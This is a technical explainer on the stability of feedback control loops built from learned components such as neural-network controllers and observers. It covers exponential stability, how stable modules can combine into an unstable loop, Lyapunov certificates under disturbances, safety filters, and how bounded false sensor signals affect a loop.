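# Stability of feedback loops built from learned components, and how exponential stability certificates combine across modules

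## Background: feedback loops, exponential stability and why stable parts can form an unstable whole

A feedback loop connects two or more systems so that the output of each affects the later behaviour of the others. A thermostat and a heated room form a feedback loop because the room's temperature determines whether the thermostat switches the heater on or off, and the heater changes the temperature. Engineers build feedback loops to hold a quantity near a target despite disturbances. They call a loop stable when the quantity stays near the target under small disturbances and returns to it once they end. In a growing number of machines, some parts of the loop are learned, meaning that engineers fit them to data instead of deriving them from physics. A learned part is usually a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers.

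A feedback loop can be unstable even when each of its parts is stable. Two components that each settle down when left alone can produce ever larger signals once each takes the other's output as its input. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of a textbook chapter on feedback, lists among feedback's drawbacks that it can cause instability and that it makes the behaviour of each part depend on the others. Control theorists have found conditions under which separate facts about the parts prove that the whole loop is stable.

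### The parts of a learned control loop

A drone flying in wind shows the parts of a feedback loop. In *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026) flew a quadrotor in a figure of eight while changing the wind, which the drone had no sensor for. The drone is the plant, the physical system under control. Its state x is the list of numbers that describes its current condition, here ten numbers for position, velocity and orientation. The input u is what the controller sends to the plant fifty times a second, here a total thrust and a turning rate about each of three axes. The wind is a disturbance w, an outside input. The designer does not choose it and knows only a bound on its size. The output is the sensor readings. In these flights a motion-capture system supplied the state; onboard sensors would have given noisier, more delayed estimates.

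The controller, usually called a policy in machine learning, is a neural network that turns the current state and a code for the wind into the next input. Another network, the encoder, produces the code from a short record of recent states and commands. If the same thrust has lately produced a sideways drift, the wind is probably blowing that way. The encoder is therefore an observer, a module that estimates hidden quantities from measurements. Xing and colleagues also trained a model that predicts the drone's next state by adding a neural correction to the ordinary equations of a rigid body. They used this model to train the controller; in flight, the loop runs from drone to encoder to controller and back to the drone. When a familiar wind returned, tracking recovered in about a second. The evidence for this recovery comes from flight tests rather than a proof of stability.

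Write x⁺ for the state one step after x. The plant and the controller then obey

x⁺ = f(x, u, w),  u = π(x).

In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) use this form in their tutorial. In their robustness analysis, w includes both outside influences and the learned model's error, so "disturbance" covers everything the designer's equations leave out.

A module is a component of such a system, with its own inputs, outputs and internal state. Modules connect in series when the output of one feeds the next and nothing feeds back to an earlier module. A weather forecast that sets the drone's route is connected in series with the drone, since the drone does not alter the weather. Modules connect in feedback, forming a closed loop, when a path leads from a module's output back to its own input. For example, the wind estimate changes the thrust, the thrust changes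 the motion, and the motion is an input to the next wind estimate. The behaviour of the whole therefore depends on how the subsystems are connected (Lanari, *Interconnected systems*).

### Exponential stability

Let |x| be the distance of the state from rest. For a drone following a path, "rest" means zero deviation from the path. The system is exponentially stable if, with no disturbance acting,

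|x_t| ≤ βα^t |x_0| for every step t,

for some α between 0 and 1 and some fixed β. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, write the same bound as k·e^(−λt), which amounts to β = k and α = e^(−λ). The bound often holds only for starting states in some region, and *Closed-Loop Finite-Time Analysis of Suboptimal Online Control* (2023) builds that region into its definition. A drone can be exponentially stable for small tilts and still fall out of the sky if it starts upside down.

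The decay rate α determines how fast the bound shrinks. The bound halves at every step when α = 0.5 and about every 6.6 steps when α = 0.9, which is still only about 0.13 seconds at fifty steps a second.

The overshoot constant β says how far the state may move away before it comes back. It cannot be below 1, because at t = 0 the bound reads |x_0| ≤ β|x_0|. It can be much larger. Take a series connection of two modules, each with a single number as its state:

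x⁺ = 0.5x + 4y,  y⁺ = 0.5y.

If x = 0 and y = 1 at the start, x takes the values 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.25 over the next five steps, then falls towards zero. The system is stable, but the state first moves to four times its initial distance from the origin. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) works through the general two-dimensional case and attributes this growth to the second component, which keeps feeding into the first as it decays.

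The two constants trade off against each other even for one fixed system. In this example x_t equals 8t·0.5^t, and because of the factor t, no β makes the bound true with α = 0.5. With α = 0.6 a β of about 16 is enough, and with α = 0.9 about 5. A designer who can choose the decay rate faces a similar trade-off. *A Note on Overshoot Estimation in Pole Placements*, by Cheng, Guo and colleagues, shows that for a controllable linear plant in continuous time and any λ > 0, some controller achieves decay e^(−λt) with an overshoot of at most Mλ^L, where M and L do not depend on λ. This bound on the overshoot therefore grows as the required decay gets faster, but only as a power of λ.

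### Two stable modules, connected

Now add a return path to the chain:

x⁺ = 0.5x + ay,  y⁺ = 0.5y + bx.

Each module alone halves its state at every step, so it is exponentially stable. The numbers a and b are the strengths of the two connections.

The fate of the pair depends on its eigenvalues, the factors by which certain fixed combinations of x and y multiply at each step. Bof and colleagues give the test: a linear system returns to rest from every start exactly when all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. Here an eigenvalue λ must satisfy (λ − 0.5)² = ab, so

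λ = 0.5 ± √(ab).

When a = b, each step multiplies the sum x + y by 0.5 + a and the difference x − y by 0.5 − a. With a = b = 0.4, the sum is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so the loop is stable, though it settles far more slowly than either module would alone. With a = b = 0.6, each module loses half its state at every step but receives 0.6 of its neighbour's, so the sum grows by 10% per step. Over 50 steps, which would take the drone's controller one second, it grows about 117-fold.

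| a | b | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | decays after an overshoot |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | decays, slowly |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1, −0.1 | grows 10% a step |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.1, −0.1 | grows 10% a step in the long run |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 ± 0.6i | spirals in, factor about 0.78 a step |

The chain in the top row is stable for any value of a. In the loop with a = 4 and b = 0.09, the return path makes the state of the same pair grow without limit, though someone inspecting the second module might dismiss a connection of strength 0.09 as negligible. The eigenvalues depend on a and b only through the product ab, so neither connection can be judged weak or strong by itself.

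Stability depends on the signs of the connections as well as their sizes. With a = 0.6 and b = −0.6, the second module opposes the first. The eigenvalues become complex, with modulus √(0.25 + 0.36) ≈ 0.78, so the state rotates by about 50 degrees a step as it shrinks. The loop is stable exactly when ab lies between −0.75 and 0.25, so opposing connections can be a good deal stronger than reinforcing ones before the loop becomes unstable.

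Even when the loop is stable, connecting the modules also amplifies the effect of disturbances. Under a constant push of 1, a module settles at 2 on its own but at 10 in the loop with a = b = 0.4, where both modules receive the push. A bench test would correctly measure the isolated module's deviation but understate its deviation in the loop by a factor of five.

The same holds beyond toy equations. *RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021), which studies assemblies of neural networks, starts from the fact that connecting two stable systems does not in general give a stable one, even when both are linear. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) notes that the parts of a stable loop need not be stable themselves. Most controllers are built to achieve something like this. For example, the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + y grows by 20% a step on its own, but pairing it with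 the controller y⁺ = −0.4x gives a stable loop, with eigenvalues of modulus about 0.63.

Vorobev, Gorbunov and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates Compliant with Black-Box Models of Devices*, give an example from power grids, meant only as an illustration. They modeled two inverters, the electronics that connect batteries or wind turbines to a grid, sharing a line. They raised the control settings from zero to the same final values in two versions of the system that differed only in the inverters' coupling impedance. The system stayed stable throughout with an impedance of 0.01 + 0.03j, but with 0.01 + 0.015j, which couples the inverters more tightly, it lost stability as the settings rose.

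A learned part can supply the return path. In *Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026), a neural network predicts the aerodynamic force on a landing drone near the ground from the drone's motion and its previous input. A conventional controller cancels the predicted force, and an observer estimates whatever the prediction missed. The tracking error and the observer's error would each die out alone, but the observer's error always drives the tracking error, as *a* does in the example. The network closes the loop because its prediction changes as the drone moves. The bound on this return effect is proportional to the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. When Zhang and colleagues capped that constant at 1.0, the mean landing error was 0.37 cm. At 2.0 it was 1.43 cm, with a standard deviation of 2.11 cm, and they report instability. This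 is suggestive evidence at best that the loop was responsible, because errors of that size are not runaway growth, and Zhang and colleagues blame sensitivity to noise and poor extrapolation, which would hurt the landing even without a loop.

### The composition problem

A system consists of N modules, each with its own state, inputs and disturbance, and each with some fact proved about it in isolation. We also know which output feeds which input and how strongly. The problem is to prove, from this information alone, that the state of the whole system stays within a computable bound as long as the disturbances stay within theirs, and that it converges exponentially to rest when the disturbances stop. The fact about each module is usually that it has a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory. The property sought for the whole system is a form of input-to-state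 stability.

*Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (2025) divides the proof in the same way, into certificates that can be checked device by device and a coupling condition on the network. It also notes a difficulty that appeared in the simpler case of the constant push above, which is that the point where a device comes to rest depends on everything connected to it and generally can't be calculated from the device alone.

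What anyone can prove from the modules' certificates depends on how much information they record. If the certificates give only the sizes of the connections, 0.6 and 0.6, the growing loop and the inward spiral look identical, so a sound method cannot certify either. *Information-Induced Conservatism Frontier of Distributed Stability Certificates* (2026) studies such losses in large networks, for instance when a summary keeps the network's eigenvalues but omits how its directions line up with modules that differ from one another.

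Size is one reason to accept such losses instead of analysing the whole system at once. Vorobev and colleagues put the number of wind turbines on Britain's transmission grid at close to 10,000, against a few hundred conventional generators. Size also limits methods that learn a certificate from data, because the number of samples they need grows prohibitively with the size of the network, according to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026). Ownership is another reason. Inverter manufacturers do not usually disclose their internal models to the grid operator, so nobody has the equations for the whole system, although each manufacturer could certify its own device.

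Learned parts also change often. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, retrained a drone's controller during flight and raised its peak speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres a second in about 100 seconds of flying. A proof about the whole system would have to be redone after every update. With a modular proof, only the new controller needs rechecking, as long as its constants remain within the limits that the composition assumed. Some methods also allow nesting. Kozachkov and colleagues treat a combination they have shown to be contracting (any two trajectories with the same input approach each other exponentially) as a single module in a larger assembly.

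Designers can choose where to draw the boundaries between modules. Many plants are unstable without a controller, so they have no stability certificate of their own. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) treats the plant and its controller as one unit and proves that adding a separately designed observer keeps the loop exponentially stable. One of its conditions is that the observer's internal model match the plant exactly. A learned model will rarely do that, and its error generally depends on the plant's state, which creates another feedback path from the plant to the estimate.

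All of these methods need a distance between states, because the inequality that defines exponential stability uses one. Choosing a distance is not hard for a drone. Ren and colleagues combine ordinary distance for position with the angle between two orientations. However, the state must also include every module's memory. In the system of Xing and colleagues, this is the whole window of recent states and commands that feeds the encoder, with fourteen numbers per time step.

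The other requirement is a known bound on the disturbance. Zhang and colleagues limit how fast the input changes by capping its step from one sample to the next. They have to assume a limit on how fast the true aerodynamic force can change, because that depends on the weather and the ground below the drone. If a gust changes the force faster than assumed, the theorem no longer covers that flight.

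## Why instability in a learned control loop is a safety problem

Engineers usually judge a learned part by its error on fixed data, such as how closely a predictor matches recorded outcomes or how closely a controller matches an expert's commands. In a loop, the part's output changes its later inputs, so it soon meets states that its own errors helped to produce. Those errors can grow with each pass around the loop. A growing oscillation may then exceed the machine's physical limits, such as the end of a joint's travel or the load that breaks a wing. Each of these claims holds for only some learned loops, but where they all hold, a learned part can pass its usual test and then wreck the machine.

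### What accuracy on fixed data leaves out

An expert controller u = −0.7x stabilises the unstable plant from the previous section, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, by turning it into x⁺ = 0.5x. A network trained to imitate the expert might instead learn u = −0.15x. If all its training data come from states within 0.01 of rest, its command on those data is never wrong by more than 0.0055, yet the loop becomes x⁺ = 1.05x and the state grows by 5% a step. The error is small only because the states are small. Stability near rest depends on the controller's slope, meaning how much the command changes when the state changes, and average error hardly measures that. A network could match the expert perfectly in large manoeuvres, get the slope near rest wrong, and still have a low average error.

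Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, found failures of this kind in simulation. Their plant was an unstable version of Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, approximated with 64 state variables and two inputs. They computed optimal trajectories and trained networks to reproduce them, with ten networks of each design at each of five data sizes from 8 to 128 trajectories. They measured each network's error on 400 new trajectories, then ran it in closed loop from 100 starting states at the edge of the training region.

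Test error was not a reliable guide to whether a network would stabilise the system. Some very accurate networks failed to bring it to rest. One followed the optimal path closely until about t = 15 and then diverged, which Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues attribute to local instability. They call the share of failures "surprisingly large" and plot each network's outcome instead of stating a percentage. Networks with lower test error did stabilise the system more often on average. But the researchers also tried two designs that add a network to a conventional linear controller, and every one of those networks, including the inaccurate ones, stabilised the system in all 100 runs.

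The same group repeated the exercise on a simulated fixed-wing drone with 13 state variables. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2022) reports that most of the standard networks failed, even well-trained ones. When the loop had a stable resting point, that point was often far from the target, so the aircraft would fly steadily at the wrong altitude or on the wrong course. The group also built networks whose slope at the target equals that of the linear controller regardless of training. This guarantees stability near the target, but even these networks had some trouble with distant starting states.

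*History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) later reported a similar gap between prediction and control. It describes controllers for a synthetic population of neurons whose response to stimulation could change in ways hidden from the controller. As training length varied, the learned network's predictive accuracy was a poor guide to its control performance. The fault lay in a slope, as in the toy example, because the network's learned sensitivity to its own actions did not keep up with the hidden change. At the main noise level, giving the network a single number estimating the current strength of the response removed this mismatch.

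Reinforcement learning usually trains a controller by running it in a simulator and rewarding good behaviour, so the score reflects how the closed loop behaves, unlike a score on fixed data. A high score still does not prove that the loop is stable. Schoellig and colleagues, in their table of methods, list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the plant, as "none intrinsic".

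The rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration include gain and phase margins, according to *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024). A gain margin is the range over which the strength of the plant's response to commands can change before the loop becomes unstable, and a phase margin is the equivalent for timing. The expert in the toy example keeps the loop stable if the plant responds to each command anywhere from 0.29 to 3.14 times as strongly as expected. The imitator has no gain margin, because its loop is unstable unless the plant responds at least 1.33 times as strongly as expected. Checking each margin separately can mislead, because Junnarkar and colleagues note that a loop with large gain and phase margins can become unstable under a tiny change in gain and phase together.

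### How errors grow in the loop

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, works out how far a slightly wrong network moves the system it controls. Let Φ be the matrix that multiplies a small deviation at each step of the deployed loop, and let d be the push that the network's error adds at each step. The state then settles away from its ideal path by about

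Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹d.

In one dimension, this is the amplification of a constant push described in the previous section, which is a factor of ten when Φ = 0.9. The network now operates in states that its training data may not contain, where its error may be even larger. The formula gives a finite result only because Lippi assumes that a conventional controller keeps running underneath the network and stabilises the loop by itself. The formula is also a local approximation, valid for small deviations.

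A network that keeps learning in operation can correct the shift, and in Lippi's simulations it did so where a frozen network failed. However, this learning adds another feedback loop, which must run slowly enough not to react to the plant's momentary swings. *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* (2026) also treats online adaptation as a loop, in which the controller helps determine which states it sees and so may perform differently than its training suggested.

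The amplification can be far worse than a factor of ten. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) consider a network that learns only from recorded demonstrations. They prove that, for some tasks, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even when the plant is exponentially stable both by itself and under the expert's control.

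The proof uses two plants that cannot be told apart from the demonstrations. Each plant has its own expert, which would destabilise the other plant. Sending no commands would keep both plants stable but would imitate the experts poorly. A smooth controller that imitates well on the demonstrated states must destabilise one of the two plants. In simulations of such a plant, sending no commands or random ones gave larger errors at first but eventually smaller errors than every learned controller, because the stable plant kept damping the errors.

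This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also show ways around it. If the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states, ordinary imitation works with limited growth in error, even for some plants that are unstable without control. In their simulations, it also helped to have the controller commit to several commands at a time without checking the state between them, which opens the loop and lets the plant's own stability damp the error. The result also applies only to continuous commands. When an imitator picks from a finite set, such as chess moves, earlier work shows that errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task.

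### When growth reaches a physical limit

Instability near the target does not always cause damage. A thermostat makes a room's temperature rise and fall for as long as it runs, but a swing of half a degree is harmless. In real machines, deviations from the target also tend to stop growing, because motors and valves have limited output. The state may then settle into a steady oscillation or come to rest away from the target. The danger depends on whether the growth stops before the machine exceeds its safe limits.

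Limited actuators make instability more dangerous on a plant that is unstable without control. If the command in the toy plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u cannot exceed 1 in size, the state escapes from every start more than 5 from zero, even under the expert, because the strongest possible correction is smaller than the growth. An oscillation that carries the state past this limit therefore makes recovery impossible. Simulations can hide this escape. Lippi's simulated exoskeleton joint stops at ±5 radians, partly to keep the numbers from diverging, whereas a real joint would strike its end stop while attached to a person's leg.

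An X-15 rocket plane broke up over California on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams, after its adaptive controller began to oscillate. The controller, an MH-96, adjusted its own gain (the strength of its corrections) in flight, and had to lower it during descent because control surfaces have more effect in thicker air. According to NASA's history of the flight, the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at about 36 km, diving upside down but with enough height to recover. The controller then began to oscillate, which prevented it from lowering the pitch gain as the air thickened. The aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently until the load exceeded 15 g and the aircraft broke apart.

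The X-15 is imperfect evidence about learned controllers. The MH-96 followed a fixed rule for changing its gains and contained no neural network. The accident board attributed the original loss of control to the pilot's distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, and an electrical disturbance added to his workload. The oscillation came late in the sequence, but it removed the chance to recover. It began in conditions far from those of a normal descent.

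### Is closed-loop testing enough?

A sceptic could reply that the remedy is simply to test the whole loop. The Burgers experiments support that view, since 100 closed-loop runs exposed failures that 66,060 test points had missed. Tests also exercise the real hardware, including effects that the equations omit.

Tests support only limited conclusions about rare failures. A controller that fails in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent runs. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, an engineer would need about three million runs without a failure, all drawn from the conditions the machine will meet. A simulator can supply that many runs, but its designer chooses the disturbances, which may differ from those the machine will meet.

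Untested states are a larger problem when the state has many dimensions. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues show that if a single random test point has probability F of missing the worst error by more than a given amount, the probability that N points all do so is F^N. Suppose the dangerous states fill a ball with a tenth of the radius of the tested region. In two dimensions the ball fills 1% of the region, and 66,060 uniformly random points would almost surely hit it. In 64 dimensions it fills 10⁻⁶⁴ of the region, and the same number of points would almost surely miss it. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the worst error by optimisation. The calculation somewhat overstates the risk for real loops, which tend to visit only a small part of their state space, but a disturbance can push a loop outside that part.

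A test can also be too short to reveal instability. *A Deep Learning Framework for Optimal Feedback Control of High-Dimensional Nonlinear Systems* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, 2022) reports networks that stabilised a related system with 30 state variables from almost every starting state tried, in simulations of 8 time units. The network that diverged at about t = 15 would have passed a test of that length. The two systems differ, so this is not evidence against the 2022 networks. In the toy example, a state that starts at 0.01 and grows by 5% a step takes 95 steps to reach 1.

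Rare disturbances matter most when they persist. *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (2024) reports simulations of a distillation process in which the measurement noise always took its most extreme values. One of the learned controllers regulated the temperature worst and sent the most erratic commands, while another performed much better. Such a run would almost never happen if noise were independent from one moment to the next, but real disturbances often last. A gust continues for seconds, and a faulty sensor can read high for hours.

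A stability proof covers every starting state in a region and every disturbance within a bound, including those no one thought to try. But the proof applies only to a mathematical model, so engineers still need tests to find out whether the real plant behaves like the model.

### Stable systems that are unsafe, and the reverse

In the narrow sense used in control theory, a system is safe if its state never leaves a set of allowed states. Stability neither implies safety nor follows from it. Suppose a system has overshoot constant 5 and there is a wall at distance 3 from the resting point. If the state starts at distance 1, the stability bound allows it to reach distance 5. The two-module chain from the previous section, which reaches distance 4 from such a start, would hit the wall on its way to rest. Using the bound alone, a designer could guarantee safety only for starts within distance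 3/5 = 0.6 of the resting point. A stable system can also be unsafe because of how it interacts with its neighbours. In a line of vehicles, for example, controllers that are each stable on their own can amplify one driver's braking from car to car.

An unstable system can stay safe for the length of a short task. If the state starts at 0.5 and grows by 10% a step, it crosses the wall at step 19, so a ten-step task ends safely with the state at about 1.3. Stability matters more the longer the system has to run, and a controller whose task has no planned end cannot rely on stopping before the state reaches the wall.

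Barrier functions address safety directly. A barrier function h is positive inside the allowed set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller must choose inputs that satisfy

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. If h starts positive, it can shrink but never become negative. With the wall at 3, h(x) = 3 − x and γ = 0.2, the state may use up at most a fifth of the remaining distance in each step, so from x = 1 it may move no further than 1.4. A safety filter applies this rule to a learned controller: it lets a command through if the inequality holds and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it. The rule does not require the state to return to rest, and a machine that stops just short of the wall and stays there satisfies it.

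A barrier function often depends on a stable loop underneath. The filter needs a model to predict x⁺, and designers often use a simple one, such as a drone that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. A faster inner controller then makes the real drone follow the model. If the real drone always stays within 0.4 of the model, the designer can move the wall from 3 to 2.6 in the model, and the real drone will stay clear of the real wall. The 0.4 has to cover any overshoot and the worst expected gust. If the inner loop is unstable, the gap between the model and the real drone may have no limit, in which case no margin is large enough.

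### False sensor signals

A bound on disturbances also covers some deliberate attacks. Suppose an attacker can add a false signal a to the sensor reading, of size at most 0.1. In the toy example the expert then sends u = −0.7(x + a), and the loop becomes

x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.7a.

The attacker does the most harm by holding the signal *a* at one extreme, which moves the state to a distance of 0.07/0.5 = 0.14 from rest. Random errors spread evenly over the same range would partly cancel, leaving a typical deviation of about 0.05. The bound of 0.14 does not depend on how the errors are distributed, so it holds even if the attacker knows the controller and chooses each signal accordingly.

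How far an attacker can move the state depends on how stable the loop is. A weaker controller, u = −0.25x, reacts less to the false signal but gives x⁺ = 0.95x − 0.25a, and the same attack moves the state to 0.5. With the faulty imitator, u = −0.15x, the state has no bound, and a false signal of any size can start growth that continues after the attack ends.

This treatment leaves out attackers who can exceed the assumed bound. Someone who replaces a satellite-navigation signal can report any position. A check that rejects implausible readings can make a bound credible, but only if the loop remains stable without the sensor. Replaying old readings is harder to cover, because the error is the difference between the old state and the present one, which grows as the system moves away from the old state. The attack then acts as a new feedback path instead of an outside input. An attacker who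 blocks or delays messages changes the connections of the loop, and one who corrupts the training data or alters the network's weights changes the controller itself. A proof about the original loop does not apply to any of these altered systems.

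## What a stability certificate proves when there are disturbances

We found the bounds in the toy examples by solving each loop by hand, which works because the loops are small and mostly linear. We can't do this for a nonlinear plant controlled by a neural network. A Lyapunov function V lets us bound the trajectories without solving the equations. V is zero at rest, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. Checking this decrease over a single step gives a bound for all later steps. V and the constants in its inequalities form a certificate.

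### From one step to all steps

Suppose that every state x satisfies

c₁|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂|x|²  and  V(x⁺) ≤ ρV(x),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Applying the decrease t times gives V(x_t) ≤ ρ^t V(x_0). The bounds that tie V to distance then give

c₁|x_t|² ≤ V(x_t) ≤ ρ^t V(x_0) ≤ ρ^t c₂|x_0|².

Dividing by c₁ and taking square roots leaves

|x_t| ≤ √(c₂/c₁) · (√ρ)^t · |x_0|.

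This is exponential stability with overshoot constant β = √(c₂/c₁) and decay rate α = √ρ.

The two-module chain from the first section, x⁺ = 0.5x + 4y and y⁺ = 0.5y, shows why V usually differs from squared distance. If the chain starts at x = 0, y = 1, squared distance rises from 1 to 16.25 in one step, so it can't serve as V. The function V = x² + 42y² works, with ρ = 0.81. It weights y heavily because y can push x far from rest in the next step.

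| Step | x | y | Distance from rest | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 26.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0625 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

Here c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 42, so the certificate proves α = 0.9 with β ≈ 6.5. The true value of β, from the first section, is about 5. Certificates typically overestimate β in this way because their constants have to be valid but not tight.

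*Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) proves that a discrete-time system is globally exponentially stable exactly when it has a certificate of this kind, meaning some V that satisfies the quadratic bounds and falls at each step by at least a fixed multiple of |x|². For the converse direction, from stability to certificate, the proof defines V(x) as the sum of squared distances from the origin along the whole trajectory starting at x. This sum falls by exactly |x|² at each step, because the trajectory from x⁺ is the trajectory from x without its first point.

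But the sum gives poor constants. For a system with β = 5 and α = 0.9, it guarantees c₂ ≈ 132 and ρ ≈ 0.992. The resulting bound halves about every 180 steps, whereas the true one halves every 6.6. Taking V(x) to be the largest value of |x_t|/α^t along the future trajectory preserves both β and α, since |x| ≤ V(x) ≤ β|x| and V(x⁺) ≤ αV(x). But both formulas require the future trajectories, which are what the certificate is meant to bound. The theorem therefore does not help find V, which for a neural network takes the methods of a later section. It does mean that a search for V may fail just because the candidate functions were too simple.

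### Adding a disturbance

With a disturbance w acting, V need not fall at every step. It is easiest to work with a V that behaves like distance itself instead of its square, such as √(x² + 42y²) for the chain. For such a norm-like V the bounds read c₁|x| ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂|x|, so β is simply c₂/c₁ and α is ρ. The chain now has ρ = 0.9. Suppose that each step satisfies

V(x⁺) ≤ ρV(x) + ψ|w|,

where ψ limits how much a disturbance can add to V. If |w| never exceeds w_max, then

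V_1 ≤ ρV_0 + ψw_max,

V_2 ≤ ρ²V_0 + (1 + ρ)ψw_max,

and after t steps the sum in brackets has grown to 1 + ρ + … + ρ^(t−1), which is less than 1/(1 − ρ). Therefore

V_t ≤ ρ^t V_0 + ψw_max/(1 − ρ).

The effect of the starting state fades over time, leaving only the ultimate bound. With ρ = 0.9, ψ = 1 and w_max = 0.1, the ultimate bound is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. From V_0 = 10, the bound on V drops to 1.1 after 44 steps. If V starts at or below 1, it stays there, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. If the disturbance later shrinks, the same argument applies from then on with the smaller w_max, so the state returns to rest if the disturbance fades to zero.

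Slower decay gives a larger ultimate bound, because the bound has 1 − ρ in its denominator. The same disturbance gives a bound of 0.2 when ρ = 0.5 and 10 when ρ = 0.99.

The numbers 0.9, 1 and 0.1 describe the chain when a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts on x. The certificate then guarantees that the state stays within distance 1 of rest, although the true worst case is 0.2. If the same disturbance acts on y, ψ becomes √42 and the ultimate bound becomes 6.5, although the true worst case is about 1.6. Changing the weight on y, so that V = √(x² + 10,000y²), improves the decay rate to 0.52 and the bound for disturbances on x to 0.21, close to the true worst case, but raises the overshoot constant to 100. A designer may therefore want one certificate for the start-up phase and another for the long run.

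A quadratic V can handle disturbances directly, at the price of a free parameter. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, use the inequality

|a + b|² ≤ (1 + τ²)|a|² + (1 + 1/τ²)|b|²,

which holds for any τ other than zero. Take x⁺ = 0.9x + w with V = x² and τ² = 1/9. The inequality gives V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10w², so with |w| ≤ 0.1 the state again ends up within distance 1. The proven decay rate is now √0.9 ≈ 0.95 instead of 0.9. A smaller τ would bring the rate closer to 0.9 but enlarge the ultimate bound.

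### When the certificate holds only near rest

Many certificates satisfy their inequalities only in a region around the resting state. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the undisturbed system returns to rest, and a local certificate usually covers just part of it. Consider

x⁺ = 0.5x + x³ + w.

Without a disturbance, the state returns to equilibrium if it starts less than 0.707 away from it and diverges if it starts further away. An engineer who looked only at small deviations would see the error halve at each step.

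A disturbance can carry the state out of the region where the certificate holds, after which the derivation above no longer applies. If the inequalities hold wherever V(x) ≤ r, the state stays inside as long as ρr + ψw_max ≤ r, that is, as long as

w_max ≤ (1 − ρ)r/ψ.

In the example, V = |x| and ψ = 1 work, with ρ = 0.5 + r² on the region |x| ≤ r.

| Region covered, r | Decay rate ρ | Largest disturbance covered |
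|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.092 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.136 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.084 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

A certificate for almost the whole region of attraction covers only very small disturbances, because the pull towards rest is weak near the edge. The best choice here is a region of about 0.4, and its disturbance bound is exact, since a constant push of 0.14 drives the state from rest to infinity. A report that a learned loop has a large certified region is therefore incomplete unless it also states how large a disturbance the certificate covers.

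### Stability without an exponential rate

A system is asymptotically stable if states that start near rest stay near it and eventually return, at whatever speed. This weaker property gives much less protection against disturbances. Compare

x⁺ = x − x³ + w  and  x⁺ = 0.5x + w.

The linear and cubic systems both return to rest from small deviations when w = 0. Under a constant disturbance of 0.001, the linear system settles where 0.5x = 0.001, at a distance of 0.002. The cubic system settles where x³ = 0.001, at a distance of 0.1, fifty times as far. Its correction shrinks much faster than the deviation does, so close to rest it is too weak to counter even a tiny disturbance until the deviation has grown. Halving the cubic system's deviation requires cutting the disturbance to an eighth. The ratio of deviation to disturbance grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks, so no single number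 can serve as this system's gain, the factor by which it amplifies small disturbances.

Tran and colleagues give an example of this type of system that is stable from every starting point, x⁺ = x/√(x² + 1). Starting from 1, it takes 99 steps to reach 0.1 and 9,999 steps to reach 0.01, while the linear system gets below 0.01 in seven steps. A learned controller could produce the same slow convergence if training left it with almost no response to small errors.

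### Input-to-state stability

For a module, an outside input may be a disturbance or the output of another module. Input-to-state stability (ISS) covers both. Grüne (2004), in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, credits the concept to a 1989 paper by the mathematician Eduardo Sontag. A system is ISS if every start and every bounded input satisfy

|x_t| ≤ b(|x_0|, t) + g(max|u|).

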